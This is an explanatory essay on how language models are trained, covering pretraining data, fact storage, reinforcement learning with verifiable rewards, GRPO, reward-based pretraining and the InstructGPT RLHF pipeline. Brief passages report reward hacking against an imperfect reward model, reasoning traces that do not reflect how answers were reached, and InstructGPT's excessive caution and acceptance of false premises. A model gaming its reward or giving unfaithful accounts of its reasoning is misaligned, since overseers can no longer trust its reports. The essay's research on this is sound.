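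The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this text a model needs. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, competitors typically train a model on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words and test it with an emphasis on grammar. The first round's winners, which used a design called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. LTG-BERT learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, so next-token prediction may not work as well with as little text. Still, the result shows that a network can learn a great deal of grammar without trillions of words. Most of a large corpus is therefore more useful for other things, including facts, rare words, and skills such as programming.

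The comparison with children is still rough. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first BabyLM corpora resembled what children encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The paper also cites research in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar.

Children also see what people are talking about, and people answer them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the competition's interactive-learning track had beaten the entries trained on text alone, and that no entry combining text with other kinds of input had beaten the organisers' baseline models. These were small experiments with limited substitutes for what a child sees and does, so they provide little evidence about whether sight and conversation matter to children.

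### How training differs from reading

People usually choose what to read next and read a page from top to bottom. In pretraining, software mixes the documents and packs them into passages of fixed length, 8,192 tokens in Trinity Large's case. Sirovatka and colleagues found that pieces of a long document filled one passage after another and skewed the adjustments towards a single subject. For the final phase, they held thousands of documents in a buffer. A program filled each passage by picking a document at random and taking text from where it had last stopped in that document. If the document ran out, the program picked another. The model could therefore train on the middle of a book long after the beginning, with unrelated material in between.

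Developers control the order of training data in broad phases. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on a varied mixture for the first 15 trillion tokens and a higher-quality one for the last 5 trillion. The model has no way to skip a page or return to one.

A language model can't check claims during training. The loss depends only on which token comes next, so training on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes "Sydney" more probable in that context, just as training on a true sentence would make "Canberra" more probable. The model usually gives the true answer a higher probability if that answer appears more often or fits better with other text. Filters remove some bad sources in advance, but they rely on a page's address, form and style, so a well-written error can pass all of them.

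A person may remember that a surprising claim came from a tabloid, but a language model has no record of where its facts came from. Pretraining text usually doesn't include the page's address, and the only lasting effect of a training step is a small change to the model's parameters. When a chatbot names the source of a fact without looking it up, it is generating a likely reference, which may be right, especially if the source is famous.

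### Rare facts, storage and reversal

Language models generally need many documents to learn a fact that a person can sometimes learn from one page. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted, for each one, the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

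To test whether questions about famous things are just easier, the team also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to some questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which indicates that the documents made a difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer the rarest questions well. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question helped much more.

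Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that varied wording matters as well as repetition. They trained models on biographies of invented people so that they could control what the corpus contained. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could memorise the text and still fail to answer questions about the person, even after being trained on questions about other people. Including several rewordings of each biography largely solved the problem. This helps explain why developers now have trillions of tokens of web text rephrased.

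*Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, a 2024 paper, used invented biographies to measure how much knowledge a model can store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits. A date within a known century takes about 15 bits, so that is enough for over 900 million such dates. The paper estimates that this capacity exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

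When a large model doesn't know an obscure fact, the main reason is more often that the fact appeared too few times among too much other text than that the model lacked room to store it. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times could store only about a twentieth as many of those facts. Putting a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of useful text recovered much of the loss. Training can therefore make use of sources if developers leave them in, but this doesn't mean that the model remembers where each fact came from.

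*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, so their figure measures raw memorisation, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage of facts about people. Both figures come from artificial data, and a model's capacity for facts from ordinary web pages could differ.

What a model learns can also depend on word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, from 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". A person who learns this can also say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but it almost never gave the right description for a name. When asked about real celebrities,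 GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Many more web pages introduce Tom Cruise and then mention his mother than introduce his mother and then mention him.

The failure affects facts stored in the model's parameters. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, a good model can easily answer in either direction. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues largely removed the problem in their experiments by also training on text with the word order reversed, except inside names. This doubles the text to process. Varied phrasing in an ordinary corpus also reduces the problem, because a widely discussed fact will appear in both orders.

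### Two more literal kinds of machine reading

Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which began running in January 2010, fits the phrase "reading the internet" better than a chatbot does. Tom Mitchell's team gave it hundreds of categories (such as cities) and relations (such as which company makes which product), with about a dozen examples of each. NELL searched web pages for phrases that occurred around the known examples, used those phrases to find new examples, and used the new examples to find more phrases. It stored each result as a separate statement with a confidence level.

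After 67 days, NELL had about 242,000 statements, of which an estimated 74% were correct. By 2018 it had 120 million at varying levels of confidence, including one that tea is served with biscuits. One mistake could lead to another. NELL classified internet cookies as baked goods, and after processing sentences about deleting both cookies and files, it classified files as baked goods too. Researchers could find and delete a wrong statement, which is much harder to do with a language model's parameters. But NELL produced a database of facts and could not hold a conversation.

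The other kind of reading happens when someone asks a question. In late 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a simple text browser. The model issued commands to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation, then wrote an answer with the quotations as references. Nakano and colleagues trained it on demonstrations by people using the browser, then on human comparisons of answers. On questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, evaluators preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

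ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer web search that works in the same general way. The model writes a query, software runs the search and adds text from the results to the prompt, and the model then generates its answer. The search doesn't change the model's parameters. It makes up for several weaknesses of pretraining, because the system can find a rare fact on one page, use news from after its training, and tell the user where the information came from.

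The references still need checking. In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four search services that used language models, including Bing Chat, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the services' answers. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious problems with sources in 31% of the answers, including missing references and references that did not support the claim.

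## Reinforcement learning and its use on text

OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 in 2020 without reinforcement learning. Developers have since made it a standard part of training, especially for models that work through a problem before answering.

### The terms applied to text

A reinforcement learner faces a **state**, chooses an **action** and receives a **reward**. Its **policy** is the rule it uses to choose, usually a probability for each action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard letters s, a, r and π for these, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. This is difficult because the reward often comes late. A player who wins after 40 moves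 may have made several bad ones, and the result doesn't show which they were.

When a language model answers a question, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. After "What is 7 × 8?" the model might generate "It", then "is", then "56", with each token added to the text to make a new state. The policy is the language model, because P(next token | previous tokens) gives a probability for every action in every state. The reward usually comes at the end, and might be 1 if the final answer is 56.

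Any language model fits this description, even one trained without rewards. To tell whether a system is a reinforcement learner, one has to know how its developers set its parameters.

### Imitation and reward

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned by both imitation and reinforcement. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players in recorded games, which is like next-token prediction with moves in place of tokens. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it won. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and became stronger still. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games and score every one correctly, whereas no such rule determines whether an essay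 is good.

**Imitation learning** means learning to reproduce recorded behaviour, and in pretraining a language model imitates the people who typed the corpus. Levine's essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, describes a language model as a model of which keys people press at a computer. The training objective contains no reward for solving a maths problem, and making the answer look like something a person would write counts as much as making it correct.

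Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in that the system is scored, and this does not require live practice. Levine and his colleagues used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program trains on recorded dialogues with rewards attached. In one task, an agent had to ask questions to work out which picture its partner had in mind. They trained three agents on the same dialogues. One received a reward for questions that led to the right picture, another also lost points for questions that produced a yes or no, and a third lost points when its questions received any uninformative reply, such as "I don't know". Pure imitation would not let researchers choose which questions to encourage, because the recorded dialogues alone determine what the agent learns to ask.

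The calculations behind the two methods are nevertheless very similar. Tsilivis and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on text as guess-and-check: the model generates some answers, a reward function scores them, and the program trains on those answers with the ordinary next-token loss, weighted by the score. For each token, the adjustments push in these directions:

pretraining: raise ln P(token in the recorded text)

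reinforcement learning: raise weight × ln P(token in the model's own text)

A positive weight makes the token more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable. Pretraining uses text written mostly by people and weights all of it equally, whereas reinforcement learning uses text the model generated and weights some of it more than the rest.

By this definition, GPT-3 was a deep network but not a reinforcement learner, because it learned only by imitation. ChatGPT was trained with some reinforcement learning from people's preferences. The label fits best, though still only partly, for later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025). These models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and they learned to do this well through rewards for correct answers.

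People call AlphaGo a reinforcement learner even though, like a chatbot, it began with imitation. But AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program can learn without human games. A chatbot probably could not learn without human text, because English vocabulary and spelling are conventions that a program could not discover by playing against itself.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's responses to questions with known answers. The model writes its working between two markers and puts its final answer in a box. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which a program extracts the boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program can check whether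 the code passes a set of tests. Training maximises the expected reward, which under this rule is the proportion of correct answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025, when it released R1 and described how it had trained the model. The clearest case is R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, without first training it to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format. During training, the model's responses grew longer and began to include checks and fresh attempts. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added stages of imitation when it trained R1.

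The algorithm was **Group Relative Policy Optimization** (GRPO). For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and the program scores each one relative to the others. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how GRPO uses the average and spread of a group's rewards to calculate the weight on each answer, called its **advantage**:

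advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. (Software that divides by 3 instead of 4 when computing the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.) The program then makes every token of the correct answer more probable in its context and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move a token's probability.

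If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to whichever result is unusual for that question. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect. When a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and the group size is eight, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them.

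All the tokens in an answer also share the same advantage, so if a solution contains a mistaken step but reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake too. The reward doesn't require the answer to depend on the working. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by cutting the working off at successive points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. If the model would give the same answer after the first few words, the remaining words had little influence on it.

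One study applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks. Accuracy improved overall, but the influence of the model's written working on its answers fell on 19 tasks and was close to zero on 18 by the end of training. On tasks where the working ended up with little influence, training the model to answer immediately gave similar results. The working's influence reliably increased only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, presumably because the model could not do those tasks without it. Training the model on a few good worked solutions before RLVR largely fixed the problem. A larger model may depend more on its working when solving harder problems, but the long explanation that a reasoning model prints is not necessarily how it reached the answer.

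### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Questions with checkable answers are scarcer than ordinary text. In 2025, two research groups tried to get rewards from ordinary text instead, which brings reinforcement learning closer to what the popular claim describes.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, called their method Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The program shows the model part of a document, such as "Electric force grows with charge", where the next word is "size". The model writes out reasoning about what might come next and then makes a prediction. It gets a reward of 1 for "size", or for a longer prediction that matches the text exactly and stops where a token ends. Any other prediction gets 0. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO compares them.

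The team used 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions and skipped positions where the next token was easy to guess. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason by imitating R1's answers. Predicting directly, this original model got 41.6% of tokens right on the broadest of three test sets and 20.4% on the hardest. RPT raised those figures to 45.1% and 23.8%, which matched a 32-billion-parameter model predicting in the ordinary way. When the original model had to reason first, it got only 3.3% right on the broadest set, so much of the training must have gone into teaching it an unfamiliar task.

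RPT also raised accuracy on a set of questions with checkable answers from 51.2% to 56.3%. Further RLVR raised it to 58.3%, while the original model reached 52.7% after the same RLVR. Ordinary next-token training on the same maths text cut accuracy to 10.7%. That last comparison may overstate RPT's advantage, because training on short printed solutions could have made the model stop writing the long working it relied on.

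The method requires a lot of computation. Predicting one token can involve generating eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens each, whereas ordinary pretraining calculates the probabilities for that token directly. The main experiment ran for 1,000 steps of 256 positions each and so predicted about 256,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the number GPT-3 trained on in a single step.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a more finely graded reward. The model again writes a thought before the next token, but the reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

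reward = ln P(true token | text so far, thought) − ln P(true token | text so far)

If the true token has a probability of 0.1 without a thought, a thought that raises it to 0.4 receives a reward of ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, or 1.39. A misleading thought that lowers it to 0.05 receives −0.69. A slowly updated copy of the same model provides the probability without the thought, which keeps the baseline steady. Unlike RPT, the method gives partial credit, so a helpful thought receives a higher reward than a useless one even when neither makes the true token the most likely.

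The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, tested RLP on two main models. The table gives average percentage scores across maths and science tests. The comparison model had more next-token training instead of RLP, then the same post-training as the RLP model.

| Model | Comparison | RLP | Comparison after post-training | RLP after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
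| Nemotron Nano, 12B | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

For the larger model, RLP on 250 million tokens replaced the last 200 billion of the 20 trillion pretraining tokens. Most of the 18.5-point gain came from science questions, and the score on one maths competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. Post-training reduced the lead over the conventionally trained model to 2.8 points, and that model finished ahead on the science tests that average over four sampled answers, by 66.9% to 64.8%. Much of RLP's gain would therefore have come from post-training anyway.

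RLP also requires a lot of computation. In one comparison, ordinary training could process 6 billion tokens with the same computation that RLP used for 170 million. RLP still averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary training. But it applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token in each document, and applying it to every token would multiply the computation again. Shorter thoughts would require less computation, but when Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited them to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, far below the model's starting score. They also compared RLP with their own implementation of RPT at equal computation, and RLP scored 42.9% to RPT's 35.7%.

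Researchers have continued this work in 2026, partly by trying to reduce the computation it requires. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to looped models, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers several times and so don't have to write out their reasoning as tokens. *REER-PT* (2026) generates explanations in advance, inserts them into the corpus, and trains on the result with standard next-token prediction. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) questions the reward, because ordinary text usually has many acceptable continuations. In the example about electric force, "magnitude" would be as sensible as "size" but would earn nothing under RPT. RLP's partial credit doesn't solve this problem, because it also measures only the probability of the word the author chose.

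Both methods also began with models that had already trained on trillions of tokens in the usual way. Their results show that rewards can improve a text predictor late in its training, but not whether a network could learn language this way from the start.

### Whether rewards add abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models better at maths and programming tests. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them abilities that the base model lacked or makes them use existing abilities more often. If it mostly makes them use existing abilities, what a reasoning model can do still comes largely from the text it trained on.

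Most of the argument turns on a measure called **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Imagine a test with two problems. A base model solves one of them 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. Accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model scores 99.7% and the trained model only 50%.

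Yang Yue and colleagues found a pattern like this in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). In their graph, the trained model is ahead at k = 1, but the base model has overtaken it by k = 256. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently, along lines of reasoning that the base model could already follow. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) calls this graph the central exhibit in the debate. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other studies that also suggest RLVR mainly amplifies what the base model already does.

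In an experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, reinforcement learning succeeded by selecting a method the model already had. The task was to tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. After pretraining on data in which a quarter of the examples showed the working, the model wrote out the working a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it guessed, and was right half the time. Its accuracy over random samples was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, but it did no better than chance when it always took the most probable token, because it then always guessed. Suppose a program now trains the model only on its own correct answers. Of these, 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%, contain the working, so the model will write it out 40% of the time. Another round raises that to 57%, and the next to 73%. In the experiments, the most probable answer switched from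 guessing to working once the proportion with working passed about a third.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning when k is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has about a 23% chance of finding the right answer in 256 attempts, so some of the base model's successes at large k could be luck. Another reply is that a tight limit on response length can hide a crossover or create a false one. Base models often ramble, and a response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. In one comparison in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, the tightest limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses.

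Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces losses in coverage to problems that the base model rarely solves. Few of the groups that GRPO samples contain a correct answer to such a problem, so training seldom reinforces the rare solution, and parameter changes from training on other problems can erase it. Zhou proposes rewarding the model only on problems that the base model solves often enough, and keeping it close to its original behaviour on the rest. In three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with standard GRPO.

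*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that some loss is unavoidable. It treats a model as a collection of strategies that many problems share, and training as shifting probability between them. Once the strategies are specialised, any update that raises average single-attempt accuracy must reduce success on at least one problem. However, the curves need to cross only if the losses reach the hardest problems, so the proof is compatible with Zhou's result.

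The case for new abilities is strongest for long problems. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply to reasoning the same arithmetic that can make the ability to produce multi-digit answers seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), while one that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it 17% of the time. Training on single steps could therefore let a model solve, fairly often, problems that had looked impossible for it.

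To test this, the team invented four systems of symbols with their own rules, so that pretraining would be little help. In one, the model had to combine two settings of a toy cipher machine by adding letters, with A as 0 and the alphabet starting again after Z, so "A, C, Z" plus "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 one-step problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed many of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those they could now solve. The product of the success rates on the individual steps also predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

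This is good evidence that practice on simple steps can carry over to longer problems that the training never included. Whether the result is a new ability depends on what counts as new. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails 128 times in a row, but a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Yue's side could say that the model could already produce the solution, though rarely. Someone who wants a correct answer could reasonably reply that a solution that turns up once in 400 attempts is of little use, particularly without an answer key to identify it. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had previously done well.

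In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, directly with GRPO, much as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and its responses doubled in length to about 6,500 tokens. The team then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement.

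The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the benefit came from later choices, which were harder to imitate. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before catching a mistake, but forcing the base model to write it according to a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its own most probable responses didn't help on AIME problems either. These results count against the simplest version of the selection theory, in which reinforcement learning only makes a model favour the responses to which it already gave the highest probability. The trained model seems to have learned which word to write at a few important points.

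The team also compared the models over many attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once, from a separate run with more samples.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with the trained model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination beats the trained model by about 6 points there, probably because it keeps more of the base model's variety. Its lead over the base model is less certain, since the margin of error includes zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the trained model found solutions unavailable to the base model, and that running two models at once requires more computation per attempt. The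 models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

The two camps agree more than they appear to. RLVR changes how likely a model is to take steps that it already takes at least occasionally, and it can't reward a solution that never appears. Over many rounds and steps, these changes can produce long solutions that the base model would almost never complete. Some of this is more than selection, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment the rewards improved the individual steps. But in every experiment here, the language the models reason in and the arithmetic and general knowledge they use came from pretraining.

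### The share of reinforcement learning in the largest models

The leading American companies do not fully disclose how they divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't calculate the split for the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. *LoopRPT*, a paper on training methods, still describes next-token prediction as the dominant objective, but that is a statement about the field, not a measurement of any commercial model.

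Even a published figure for reinforcement learning's share of training would need careful reading. Counting tokens of training text would understate that share, since the model generates many tokens of its own for each question. Counting computation would be fairer but wouldn't measure how much each stage contributed to the model's abilities. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment, for instance, reinforcement learning was decisive but used a tiny fraction of the total training examples.

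## How a text predictor was made to converse

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, another exam question, or a forum reply. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a question, add further questions, supply background to it, or give a rambling or unhelpful answer.

### The same prompt before and after post-training

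The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) prints the output of Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, for the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model continued as if the prompt came from a homework-help website. It wrote that "greta r" had asked the question on 20 November 2013 and that "jill d" had answered it five minutes later. The printed output names no causes of the war.

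*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, responded to the same prompts. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, none of them about a frog. InstructGPT started the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog looks for a time machine. Another prompt asked what a list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

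The researchers picked these prompts to make a point, but they did not pick the best outputs. They note that GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time. A base model can often answer a question, but users can't rely on it to attempt an answer.

### Three steps from GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI first paid people to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The same people had written most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, again by next-token prediction.

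In the second step, people ranked answers that the models had generated. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor put between four and nine answers in order from best to worst. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so a single ranking provides many comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a **reward model**, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters that takes in a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

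P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If both answers have the same r, the probability that the contractor prefers A is 50%. If A's r is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, applied to the contractor's actual choice, so it raises r for the answers people preferred and lowers it for the others. The finished reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors themselves agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

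The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts drawn from about 31,000 that customers had sent, the reward model scores each answer, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges these answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback reaches the model only through the reward model, which imitates it.

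The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that trains against it for long enough may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned by imitation:

score = r − β × ln [P(answer | new model) / P(answer | imitation model)]

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" sets β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the imitation model, to 0.02. If the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the imitation model to write a particular answer, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14. The researchers also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this step, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. This recovered most of the loss.

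For this early model, OpenAI did publish how much computation each stage took. Pretraining GPT-3 required 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day). Training on the written answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% as much as pretraining.

People preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not simply learned its trainers' tastes.

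The small model beat the large one because it attempted what people had asked for, not because it had more knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT was also not mainly a chatbot. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts that the researchers categorised were chat, while 45.6% asked for a piece of writing.

### The people who did the labelling

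OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened applicants for, among other things, how well they recognised offensive or sensitive text and how far their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

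The finished model reflects the instructions that the researchers wrote for the contractors. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, but that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive caution came partly from telling contractors to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered as if the premise were true and cited "some experts". The researchers think the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

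Other people did harsher work for less money. A 2023 TIME investigation, cited by the University of New Mexico, reported that OpenAI had outsourced data labelling to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. Some had to read graphic descriptions of violence and abuse. According to TIME's headline, their work was meant to make ChatGPT less toxic. It was a different job from writing model answers or ranking them.

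### How much of the ability came from the corpus

Some users got GPT-3 to converse before InstructGPT existed. They began the prompt with a sentence introducing a conversation with a friendly and helpful AI assistant, added a line or two of dialogue, and let the model write the assistant's next reply. This worked because the training corpus contains interviews, plays and forum threads, and a model that predicts them well must be able to continue a dialogue.

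*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how little further training a base model needs. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites, including Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. People then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. The figure was 65% against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

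None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a conversation with more than one exchange. The model could still hold a longer conversation, and referred back to things said earlier, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, a new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network how conversation works, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

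Zhou and colleagues' **superficial alignment hypothesis** holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Their results support the part about knowledge better than the part about capabilities. LIMA still fell short of GPT-4 in ways that people who use a chatbot every day would notice. GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time, and the researchers concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer from LIMA.

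To study the effect of post-training, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base version of the same model ranked each token the chat version chose. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two models differed, the chat version often chose words such as "However", "Thank" or "sorry", while the facts in the answers mostly came at positions where the two models' choices matched. The researchers then gave base models, with no post-training, a prompt containing general instructions and three sample answers in a polite, well-organised style. With this prompt, the strongest base models matched or beat their post-trained counterparts on the team's own set of test requests.

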